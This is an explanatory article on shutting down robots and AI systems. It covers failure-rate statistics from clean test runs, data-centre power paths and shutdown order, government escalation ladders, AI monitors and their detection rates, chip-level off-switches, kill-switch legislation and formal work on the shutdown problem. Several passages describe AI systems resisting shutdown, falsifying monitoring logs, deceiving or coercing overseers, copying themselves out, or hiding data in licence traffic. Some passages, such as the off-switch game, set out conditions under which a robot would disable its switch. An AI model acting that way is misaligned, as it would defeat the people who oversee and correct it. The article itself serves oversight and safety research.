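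The start was less safe than its orderly procedure suggests. The Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* notes that the pile had no radiation shielding and no cooling system, and that official historians still saw a "gamble" in running the experiment in a crowded city. The clean run could not by itself show that the start was safe, because one success is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 95%. The group had good reason to trust the pile because of the physics and the thirty smaller piles they had built earlier.

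### What clean runs prove

Engineers without such a theory have to rely more on counting. Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

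| Clean runs | Exact upper bound | 3 ÷ n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

The 1% bound after 300 clean runs is not very reassuring. At a 1% failure rate, a team that starts the robot 20 times a week would have an 18% chance of at least one failure each week. If one of the 300 runs had failed, the upper bound would be about 1.6%.

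Runs that resemble each other provide less evidence. If the engineers repeat each of ten starting positions thirty times, but the outcome depends entirely on the position, their 300 runs test only ten cases and the bound is 26%. Varying the position, the battery charge and the lighting makes each run more informative.

The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. Suppose the robot made all 300 runs on a vinyl floor, but one in five of its future runs will be on carpet. The engineers have no data on carpet, where the robot might fail every time, so the upper bound across all future runs is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100% = 20.8%. Ten test runs on carpet would lower that bound more than another thousand on vinyl.

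Even a small update to the model resets the count. An engineer can sometimes show that a change to the gripper code in a conventional program doesn't affect the legs, but in a learned model the same parameters may influence both. A team that makes 60 runs a week and updates the model every Friday never gets the bound below 3 ÷ 60 = 5%. Freezing the model for five weeks would bring it down to 3 ÷ 300 = 1%.

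The figure also doesn't apply to real use if the system behaves differently under test, which can happen without any intention to deceive. A controller that has learned to balance on the frame may rely on small tugs from the rope, and a camera can see the frame. A language model may recognise a test from its wording or from an implausibly tidy set of files. 300 clean runs then support an upper limit on the failure rate in tests, but they don't establish the rate elsewhere. Running more of the same tests doesn't fix this, though making them more realistic helps.

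### A new model's first internal use

For a model in a data centre, the equivalent of putting the robot's feet on the ground is its first internal use, when the developer's employees start giving it work. This can be risky because they may connect it to code, passwords and valuable systems. The Hugging Face breach began during an internal evaluation of an unreleased model, so checks that start just before public release are too late.

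The developer can follow the same order as for the robot. Engineers first test the server shutdown and the network filters without loading the model. They then load the model without tools, so it can only produce text, and replay recorded tasks from an earlier model. Next they give it one tool in a sandbox, then let a few employees use the model under close supervision, and finally open it to the rest of the company. Each stage needs a written limit, such as no attempts to reach a blocked address, and a named person who can refuse to continue.

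The numbers are much larger for a model than for a robot. If the model completes 3,000 replayed tasks without a serious failure, the upper bound on its serious failure rate is 0.1%. At 50,000 tasks a day from employees, there could still be 50 serious failures a day. In Anthropic's review of its hacking exercises, six of 141,006 runs had reached real organisations, or about one in 23,500. Engineers would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that rare. Replaying tasks is therefore a good way to find common faults, but the developer still needs to limit what the model can reach and monitor the first real tasks live.

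### How checklists fail

People often tick steps without reading them, especially after many starts, but careful reading can catch mistakes in the instructions. In one edition of AgiBot's guide, the heading for the step where the robot should begin to balance itself names the right mode, but the instruction underneath names the previous one. Someone who follows the steps from memory won't notice this, and a careful newcomer may not know which mode the robot is in when it is time to release the hook.

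A checklist works better if the operator has to record numbers. Anybody can tick "supply voltage OK" without looking, but they would have to read a meter or make up a value to write "3.8 V after 3 seconds". One person can also read each step aloud while another carries it out and reports the result.

Software can enforce a pause, but it can't ensure that the operator checks the robot. An example program from Fourier for running a learned walking controller waits for a key press before the controller takes over the joints, and asks the user to press the key only once the robot is standing firmly on the ground. The program continues after any key press, even if the robot is leaning. A better version would also check the tilt and the load on both feet.

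Teams under schedule pressure are often tempted to raise the abort limits. Suppose the knee needs 9 N·m in step 5, where the limit is 8, and visitors are due in an hour. The calculation predicted 3 to 5, so something is wrong with the knee or the calculation. Raising the limit to 10 would hide the problem, even if it looks harmless because the motor can produce 150. It would also set a precedent for raising the limit again if the next reading is 11.

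Some limits are wrong, as the trip level in Chicago was. The group could explain why the rod had dropped before they reset the trip level. A robot team could apply the same standard by requiring a written explanation before changing a limit, and by giving the decision to someone who isn't responsible for the schedule. If the explanation affects earlier steps, the team should repeat those too.

The quickest way to get past an abort is to restart the machine without finding the cause. Makers' instructions on this are inconsistent. AgiBot strictly forbids continued operation with a fault. Fourier's *Preparation Before Use*, for the older GR-1 humanoid, says only that the user needs to restart the robot if an actuator fails to start. Rainbow Robotics' *Mechanical Safety* tells users to stop, find the cause and then continue. The company's separate instructions for resuming after an emergency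 stop cover clearing people from the area, releasing the button and checking the indicator lights, but not finding the cause.

A successful restart is weak evidence that a fault has gone. If a loose connector causes trouble on one start in five, the next start has an 80% chance of looking normal. The engineers would need 14 clean starts in a row before the chance of missing such a fault fell below 5% (0.8^14 ≈ 0.044). Opening the knee to inspect the connector would probably take less time.

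## Shutting down an AI system that runs in a data centre

A data centre recovers from failures automatically, which is a problem when engineers want a system to stay off. If a server fails, management software restarts its programs on another one. If a whole site fails, the network sends users' requests to a different site. Unless somebody disables these functions first, they respond to a deliberate shutdown as they would to a failure.

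Suppose the AI core has 800 servers in 100 racks, with eight processors per server, or 6,400 processors in all. Each server draws 10 kW, so the servers together draw 8 MW, and cooling and losses bring the total to 10 MW. The walking robot's core draws 150 watts, and one person can unplug it.

### From the grid to the chip

Electricity reaches the site on a high-voltage line, and a transformer at the substation reduces the voltage. The current then passes through the main switchgear, a set of large breakers, to an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which contains batteries. Distribution panels carry it to the racks. Each server's power supply converts it to low-voltage direct current, and small converters beside each chip reduce the voltage to about one volt.

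If the grid fails, the batteries take over at once. Diesel generators usually start within 10 to 15 seconds, and a transfer switch connects them to the building. Running the whole 10 MW site on batteries for five minutes takes 10 × 5 ÷ 60 ≈ 0.83 MWh. The generators burn about 0.27 litres of fuel per kilowatt-hour, or 2,700 litres an hour at that load, so a tank of 130,000 litres lasts two days.

| Where to break the path | Who can do it | What happens |
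|---|---|---|
| Grid line or substation | Utility or grid operator | Batteries and generators take over, and the model keeps running |
| Main switchgear | The site's electricians | The same, unless they have also blocked the generators |
| UPS output | The site's electricians | The servers stop within a fraction of a second, if both supply paths are open |
| Rack breakers | The site's technicians | Only the chosen racks stop |
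| One server | Technicians, or administrators working remotely | Management software may restart the work on another server |

To cut power quickly, operators therefore have to cut it between the batteries and the chips. If they start at the main switchgear, they have to keep the generators from supplying power and then wait for the batteries to run down, which takes five minutes at full load and about twenty at quarter load.

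Large servers also tend to have two sets of power supplies on separate paths, usually called A and B, and can run on either. If each rack has one breaker for each path, the technicians have 200 breakers to open. At 30 seconds each, one person would need 100 minutes and ten people would need 10 minutes. Some operators also install batteries inside the racks, which keep the servers running for a few minutes after the rack breakers open.

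### The emergency power-off button

An emergency power-off (EPO) button cuts power to a whole room by opening the breakers between the batteries and the equipment, and it usually stops the ventilation too. This protects firefighters from live equipment and keeps fans from feeding a fire. Many US computer rooms have an EPO button because the National Electrical Code allows more convenient wiring in rooms that meet certain conditions, including having a way to disconnect everything.

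The emergency power off (EPO) button is a data centre's closest equivalent to a robot's kill switch, but operators tend to dislike it because it causes accidental outages. People have mistaken it for a door release, bumped into it with equipment, or tripped it while working on a fire alarm. In January 2005, the blogging service LiveJournal went offline after somebody pressed the button at the data centre that hosted it. Operators seldom publish such accidents, so their frequency is hard to estimate.

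Operators protect the emergency power-off button with a cover, an alarm or a second button that someone has to press at the same time. Where the rules permit, some leave the button out. These changes prevent accidental shutdowns but also make the button slower to use in an emergency, or unavailable.

Unlike a robot's emergency stop, an EPO often has normally open contacts, so a broken wire can disable it without cutting power to the room, and the fault stays hidden. A full test would reveal the fault, but it also shuts down the room, so operators put off testing. If hidden faults occur at a rate of one in a million hours and the EPO is tested every five years (43,800 hours), the formula for a single-channel cutout gives an average chance of 10⁻⁶ × 43,800 ÷ 2 ≈ 2.2% that it will fail when used.

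The test disrupts much less before a first start because the new hall has no users yet. The engineers can press the button before anybody loads the model and measure the voltage on both power paths at several racks. They should repeat the test with the grid supply switched off and the generators running, since the button has to work then too.

Even a working emergency power-off (EPO) switch has drawbacks as a kill switch. It cuts power to only one room, and the model may be running in several. In a shared hall, it also shuts down other companies' servers. Like any sudden power cut, it erases whatever is in the processors' memory.

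### Copies and the order of a shutdown

Running a model at several sites makes the service more reliable for users but harder to shut down, because every copy has to be stopped. If three sites each run a copy, and the staff at each have a 95% chance of stopping theirs within ten minutes, the chance that all three copies stop in time is 0.95³ ≈ 86%.

Engineers can usually stop a model faster through software and the network than through the power supply. A reasonable order would be:

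1. Disable automatic restarts and the rerouting of requests to other sites.
2. Close the connections that carry data out of the site.
3. Revoke the model's passwords and access keys.
4. Stop the programs that run the model, and save the logs.
5. Switch off the servers through their management controllers.
6. Open the breakers if any server is still running.

Closing the connections early limits what the model can do while the remaining steps take effect. The first five steps rely on software, so the engineers should send the commands for them over a separate management network that the model can't reach. The breakers are a backup in case that network fails or is compromised.

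When first starting a system, the developer can avoid most of this difficulty by loading the model at only one site and keeping any backup copy on storage that isn't connected to processors. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider systems confined to data centres relatively straightforward to shut down. They are unsure whether shutdown would be feasible once a system had spread widely across personal computers. For that case, they list measures that include shutting down parts of the electrical grid and using an electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics over a wide area.

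### The Brown University escalation ladder

A government may want to shut down an AI system when the company running it can't or won't. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, examines whether US authorities could then cut the electricity. It places a power cut last among six escalating responses because it is the least precise and most costly.

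| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect the network and revoke credentials voluntarily | Developer or cloud provider | The system has accounts or keys that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on computers the developer doesn't control |
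| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and the shared data centre's operator | Many private companies have to act, one missed route is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Disconnect the facility from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the system uses computers abroad |

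Colgan and colleagues explain that the first five rungs could all fail because of the same AI system. A capable system could deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, falsify the monitoring data, and compromise the computers that would carry out the order. It would therefore be misleading to treat the failures as independent. If each rung failed one time in ten, that assumption would imply that all five fail only once in 100,000 cases.

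Their example is a mid-sized firm that licenses a model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented space. Over several weeks, the system breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, while sending its owner false logs. The original developer has no control over the adapted model or its hardware, so it can't help at rung 3. They think a power cut would be most useful in cases like this, because the system is only moderately dangerous and people know which hardware it runs on. In a national emergency, they expect officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles.

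A first start should be much easier to control. One company often holds the model, the access keys and the servers, so it can carry out the first four rungs itself. If it rents the servers, it can arrange in advance for the data centre operator to shut them down on request.

For the harder cases, Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that grid rules do not provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site because its computers are harming people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually obtain a court order, but the system could copy itself elsewhere while they waited. The white paper still describes the courts as the most realistic route if private firms don't act voluntarily.

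New emergency authority over utilities would solve only part of the problem. According to the white paper, data centres kept running on backup power after losing their grid connection in two recent events. Officials would also need authority over the generators and batteries, and somebody at the site willing to switch them off. They would have to find the site first, and there are many more places to look because running a model takes far fewer computers than training it.

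Cutting the power also harms people who have nothing to do with the AI system, especially if officials disconnect a region instead of one building. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) places shutting down power infrastructure in the most severe of three classes of response, a class that would be justified only to prevent an existential disaster. He warns that a widespread loss of power could affect life support equipment. He also argues that responders must eliminate the threat before they restore power, because a dormant copy of the system could restart once the power is back.

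Gruetzemacher recommends different responses to accidental and adversarial incidents. If AI systems interact too fast for people to intervene, he wants automatic circuit breakers that stop them early and reset quickly, like the trading halts on a stock exchange. If a system is actively working against its operators, he prefers a planned series of stronger measures that people authorise one at a time. Developers can install the automatic breakers now with fairly little political difficulty. The breakers are also the better choice when a system is first started, because a false alarm does little harm while nobody depends on the system.

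### What developers have in place

OpenAI changed its response procedure after the Hugging Face breach. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (September 2026), an AI monitor reads the written reasoning of the company's agents and alerts staff when one appears to be doing something dangerous. The responders must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

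This rule removes some of the reluctance to press a switch. Responders don't have to prove that the danger is real, because stopping is the default if they are still unsure when the time runs out. But the pause depends on a person. If the alert reaches nobody, the agent may keep working, whereas a robot with a heartbeat stop would halt. OpenAI says it is aiming for fully automatic shutdown in severe cases.

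Thirty minutes could also be long enough to copy a large model out of the building. Over a link of 10 gigabits per second, a model of a trillion numbers, or 2 terabytes, could leave in about 27 minutes. At 1 gigabit per second, only about 11% of it could leave in 30 minutes. A cap on outgoing data therefore gives the responders more time, and it works whether or not the monitor has noticed anything.

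OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That would have been early enough, but OpenAI made this assessment knowing what had happened. It is harder to detect an unfamiliar problem among thousands of harmless tasks. If agents carry out a million tasks a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000, responders receive 100 false alarms a day. At 20 minutes each, these take about 33 hours to check, and people under that pressure start to dismiss alarms without investigating them.

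The other problem is that a kill switch that relies on a monitor may never receive the signal to act, because the monitor can miss incidents. Axios describes a test in which Anthropic ran a monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor never detected 20 of them, caught eight every time, and caught the other twelve only in some trials, so a single check would catch between 23% and 47% of the attacks on average. The test doesn't give a detection rate for ordinary incidents, because the attacks were deliberately difficult and the result comes from Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model.

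The research organisation METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Outside testing like this is useful before a first start because a monitor's builders tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind.

Companies that use other developers' models can buy a kill switch for their own agents. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator stop a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but the product can hardly block a credential that nobody has registered. This is the weakness of rung 2 on the Brown ladder.

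### Off-switches inside the chips

A switch inside the processor would work even if nobody knew where the processor was. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each AI chip. Each block stops its part of the chip unless it keeps receiving fresh authorization. The process has four steps:

1. The block generates a random number that it has almost certainly never used before.
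2. The chip's owner sends this number to an authorizer, who signs it with a secret key. The signed number is a licence.
3. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation uses up part of the allowance. At zero, the block stops working.

An old licence is useless because it matches a different random number. Each block also does a small but necessary task, such as sending data left or right inside the chip, so destroying a block would make the chip's results wrong. To use a stolen chip, an attacker would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

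Petrie estimates that one block needs just under 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking the signature. With 10,000 blocks, the total is

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors.

The blocks would add about 0.5% to the 80 billion transistors on Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, and about 0.19% to the 208 billion on the company's newer Blackwell chip. The space on the chip is therefore a minor burden compared with the design work and the system for issuing licences.

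The blocks would be too slow for an emergency stop. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't shut down the chips. If an authorizer stops issuing three-day licences, a chip may keep running for up to three days. Shorter licences would stop it sooner, but a brief communication failure would also shut it down. Robot engineers face the same trade-off when they set the time-out on a radio stop.

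Engineers could speed up the shutdown by cutting the power for a few seconds. A chip's allowance returns to zero whenever it loses power, so if the authorizer refuses to issue a new licence, the chip can't resume work when the electricity returns. For a first start, a developer could also issue a licence for just eight hours, so that the system would stop at the end of the day even if nobody remembered to shut it down.

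There are several serious objections to such a switch:

- **Misuse.** Whoever controls the keys could shut down a competitor or another country's hospitals. Petrie leaves open who should authorize chips, but mentions national regulators and the members of an international agreement.
- **Theft.** Somebody who stole the signing key could issue unlimited licences, and the number of blocks would make no difference. Requiring several parties to sign together reduces this risk, as does using different keys for different batches of chips.
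- **Loss.** If the keys were destroyed, the chips would become permanently unusable once their licences ran out. Backups protect against this, but every backup is another copy that somebody could steal.
- **Accidental outage.** A power failure would leave every chip waiting for a licence, including those that run important services. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of being faulty and a single fault could disable the chip, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would fail.

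Licensing would also open a small channel out of an air-gapped site. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes of data, presumably per chip per renewal. However, if all 10,000 blocks on a chip send a 16-byte random number, each chip sends 160 kilobytes, and the 6,400 processors together send about 1 gigabyte. An inspector can't easily tell random numbers from encrypted data, so a model that had compromised the computer collecting the numbers might hide information among them.

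The main difficulty is that these chips don't exist yet. Petrie expects the hardware to take years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace the chips now in use. Barnett and colleagues give hardware-based controls their lowest readiness rating, which means that there are no working prototypes. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, add that the designs still need better protection against physical tampering, possibly by states, and safeguards for the owners' private data. They see licensing as an option where the risk justifies it or governments don't trust the chips' owner. Licensing is more convincing in those cases than for a first start at a developer's own site, where the engineers can already reach the breakers.

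### Laws and bills

The most detailed current proposal is the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in July. It would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users and shut the model down. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous calendar year.

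Under the bill, the secretary of homeland security could order a company to act after a "covered incident", such as sabotage of a shutdown instruction, or unintended behaviour that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, and officials would check that it had complied. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and would receive a decision within five days, but the order would remain in force in the meantime. A mistaken order could therefore keep a service offline for a week before the company reached a court. The bill does tell officials to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the use of backup systems.

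Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. For a company that earns $36.5 billion a year from its models, $20 million is a fifth of a day's revenue. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from the website of the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that it is hard to get companies to switch off their sources of revenue. Even the largest fine might not be enough to make them do it.

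The bill is also poorly suited to an AI system's first start. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill's definition of a covered incident excludes structured testing, which is where the Hugging Face breach began. Lawyers could argue that the incident was no longer part of the test once it reached a real company, but the text doesn't settle this. It is also unclear whether a company that qualifies because of an older product would need a shutdown capability for a model it hasn't released.

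Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, has proposed a simpler rule. His AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States and let the company decide whether to use it. On 16 September 2026, he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, but Senator Rand Paul objected. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul feared an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical software, and that he proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy rejected the proposal because another study could cause further delay. A single senator can block a request for unanimous consent, so Paul's objection is little evidence of how a majority would vote.

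A third US bill, the FRONTIER Act, provides for audits of AI developers. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that the bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power could apply before a system is released, so it would be more relevant to a first start than a rule about products on sale.

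California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to have a way to shut them down fully before training began. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how risky their use was. Of these measures, the bill most closely matched the order engineers follow when they test the cutout before powering the core.

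Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. This wording suits a walking robot, for which a sudden loss of power is not a safe state. The duty depends on how people use a system, for example in hiring or critical infrastructure, rather than on how capable it is. The act also largely exempts development and testing before a system reaches the market.

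| Measure | Who decides on a shutdown | Does it reach a first internal start? | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Company, or homeland security secretary by order | Doubtful, because it excludes incidents in structured testing | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act (US) | Company | Probably not, because it concerns models for sale | Fast-track request blocked in September |
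| FRONTIER Act (US) | Commerce secretary | Possibly, because it covers development | Introduced in the House |
| Senate Bill 1047 (California) | Developer | Yes, the capability had to exist before training | Vetoed in 2024 |
| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | Person overseeing the system | Generally not | Law, but the high-risk duties don't apply yet |

Lieu wants his bill passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus in November, which gives him more influence over the next Congress if he has to reintroduce the bill.

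Supporters argue that AI systems now act as well as answer questions, and that the government needs a clear procedure before an emergency. The Brown findings support the second point, because officials would otherwise have to improvise in court. A legal duty could also make companies build and maintain a switch that they might neglect under commercial pressure.

Critics doubt that a federal order would arrive in time. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says the government very probably could not use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also fears that companies would meet the minimum requirement and then stop competing on safety. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that a mandated switch would cause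 disaster. A switch that can stop every copy of a widely used model would attract hackers, and using it could interrupt hospitals and payment systems that depend on the model.

Thierer's point about speed is persuasive for an attack that lasts minutes, but less so for one that continues for weeks, as in the Brown example. Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. Lawmakers could address this by requiring regular shutdown drills. An inspector would time the company as it stopped a model at every site, starting with the generators running and automatic restarts enabled. The first drill would cause the least disruption if it were held before the model had any users.

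## Whether an AI system would leave its switch alone

A switch can fail by accident, because a cable is crushed or a manager hesitates, but an AI system might defeat it deliberately to reach its goal, even without a survival instinct. A chess program has no feelings about its queen but protects it because losing it makes a win less likely. A more general system could protect its power supply for the same reason.

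### The argument, premise by premise

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro published an early version of this argument in 2008. The computer scientist Stuart Russell later shortened it to "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Spelled out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The system pursues a goal, which means that it chooses actions by how much they contribute to some result.
2. For most goals, the system achieves more if it keeps running.
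3. The system can tell that somebody may switch it off, and it has a way to prevent this.
4. It will therefore probably prevent the shutdown.

Not every AI system pursues a goal in this sense. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) points out that nothing in the transformer, the design behind most language models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as choosing the action with the highest expected value. However, developers now train these models to complete long tasks, and a system that keeps finding ways around obstacles behaves much like one with a goal.

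A system may have several goals at once, which also weakens the claim about most goals. Suppose the walking robot's goals are to carry a box and to do what the engineers ask. If it ignores a request to stop, it achieves the first goal but not the second. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that nobody can predict the outcome without knowing a system's goals and how much weight each has.

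Many systems can't resist being switched off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) accept in *Corrigibility* that it is easy to make a simple program stop at the press of a button. The difficulty begins when a system is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, manipulating its programmers, or building other systems without a button. A program that only balances a robot has no information about buttons, but a core that also plans routes and recognises objects through a camera might have some.

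Thorstad objects that the conclusion is too limited to support fears of catastrophe. To support a fear of human extinction, it would have to hold even when carrying on would cause extinction, which would also ruin many of the system's own goals. The objection is less reassuring to an engineer with a hand inside the robot's knee, because the robot could crush the hand and still deliver the box.

Mathematical versions of the argument make its assumptions easier to see. *The shutdown problem* (2024), by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, proves three theorems, one of which shows, roughly, that a system will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it expects a better outcome that way, and will reliably cause the press if it expects the opposite. The proof assumes that the system cares only about what happens after any tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

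Thorstad replies with the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is also a sign that somebody has seen a danger, so a system that gives weight to people's wishes should expect worse results from carrying on. At a first start, though, nobody knows whether the system gives those wishes any weight.

Another theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, concerns situations that never came up in training. It assumes that all goals that fit the training are equally likely, and describes situations in which most of them favour staying on. Thorstad objects that trained systems generalise, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. He is right that the assumption is implausible, but a system whose training included few requests to shut down has little to generalise from.

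### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this question as a game between a robot and a person. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the action and waiting for the person to approve it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to benefit the person, but it doesn't know how good or bad the action would be for them.

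Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting without asking is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2,

and switching off is worth 0. A faultless person approves the action only when it is good, so deferring to that person is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. A person who errs a fifth of the time approves a good action in 80% of cases and a bad one in 20%, which makes deferring worth

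0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.2 × (−20) = 3.2.

The robot therefore does best by leaving the switch alone, even if the person sometimes makes mistakes. The person's decision carries information about whether the action is good, whereas a power cut caused by lightning would not.

The result changes if the robot is certain that the action is worth +10.

| Robot's choice | Unsure of the action's value | Certain of +10 |
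|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | −2 | 10 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a faultless person | 6 | 10 |
| Defer to a person who errs a fifth of the time | 3.2 | 8 |

If a robot is certain that it will gain 10 by acting, and expects to gain only 8 by deferring to a fallible person, it has a reason to disable the switch, even if its certainty is mistaken.

Acting can be the better choice even when the action isn't certain to be good. If the robot's estimate of the probability that the action is good is p, acting is worth 30p − 20 and deferring to the fallible person is worth 12p − 4, so acting is better once p exceeds 16 ÷ 18, or about 89%. If the person errs only one time in twenty, the threshold rises to about 97%.

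Designers can therefore build a robot that treats a press of its switch as evidence that it has misjudged the action, and check that its confidence matches how often it is right. They can also describe each proposal clearly to the person, so that the person makes fewer wrong decisions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports the emphasis on uncertainty, since it finds that a robot without any may disable its switch if the person is fallible.

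Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that too much uncertainty makes a system useless. The loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the system has to choose from. A walking robot sends motor commands many times a second and can't ask a person about each one. It could ask before crossing the room, but the safety controller would still have to limit its speed on the way.

The game also assumes that the robot already has the right goal, the person's benefit. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes giving a system the right goal as a difficult open problem in itself. Soares and colleagues give the example of a system that has to maximise people's "internal satisfaction" and is unsure what produces it. The system might be willing to learn whether people prefer opiates or stimulants, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them.

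The risk of miscommunication can also give a robot reason not to ask its user. In one of Neth's examples, a robot considers booking a hotel that could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if the robot hears the answer correctly. If it has more than about a 1.2% chance of mishearing, it does better by not asking. Neth adds that some systems might not value information at all, for example if they give extra weight to the worst case and the evidence could mislead them.

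Even when the person makes no mistakes and the system means well, the two may do better if the system sometimes acts without asking. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has to delete files. The person knows whether the computer is old or new, and the assistant knows whether the program is written for old or new computers, but neither knows both.

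| | Program for old computers | Program for new computers |
|---|---|---|
| Old computer | +3 | −5 |
| New computer | −1 | +5 |

All four cases are equally likely. If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to approve on a new computer and refuse on an old one, for an average of (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. If it runs the old program without asking and asks only about the new program, the average is (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. Engineers therefore can't assume that a better display will always help, and should test its effect.

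### Interruptions that don't affect learning

A system that learns from rewards may come to avoid interruptions even if nobody has given it a reason to. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting a box inside a warehouse and 1 for bringing one in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to switch the robot off outside and carry it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner cared more about getting the outside boxes in. Another robot might learn to disable its off switch. Deleting the interrupted runs from the training data is likely to introduce another bias.

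Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour and keep it out of what the robot learns about the task. Some learning methods already do this. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the robot will make the best available choice next, whatever it actually does, so an interruption doesn't lower the estimate. A related method, Sarsa, bases its estimate on the action the robot actually takes next, even if an interruption forced it. Orseau and Armstrong correct this by substituting the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

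Their proof requires the robot to keep exploring, so during training it must sometimes ignore the button. In one version, the chance that a press has no effect is c ÷ √n, where n is the number of times the robot has been in that situation and c is a constant between 0 and 1. If c is 1, a press fails 10% of the time after 100 visits and 1% of the time after 10,000. A smaller constant makes the button more reliable but leaves less room for exploration. Occasional failures could be acceptable for a routine pause in software, but not for an emergency stop.

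*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) notes that policy-gradient methods, which adjust a system's behaviour directly, are not safely interruptible without modification. Developers often use such methods to train language models. Orseau and Armstrong also leave scheduled interruptions unsolved. A robot that knows it will be switched off at 2 am should put down what it is carrying beforehand, but one that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it has no reason to.

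At a first start, engineers can avoid this problem by turning learning off, so the model's weights stay the same no matter how often someone presses the switch. The problem returns if they later train the model on logs from those sessions.

### Corrigibility

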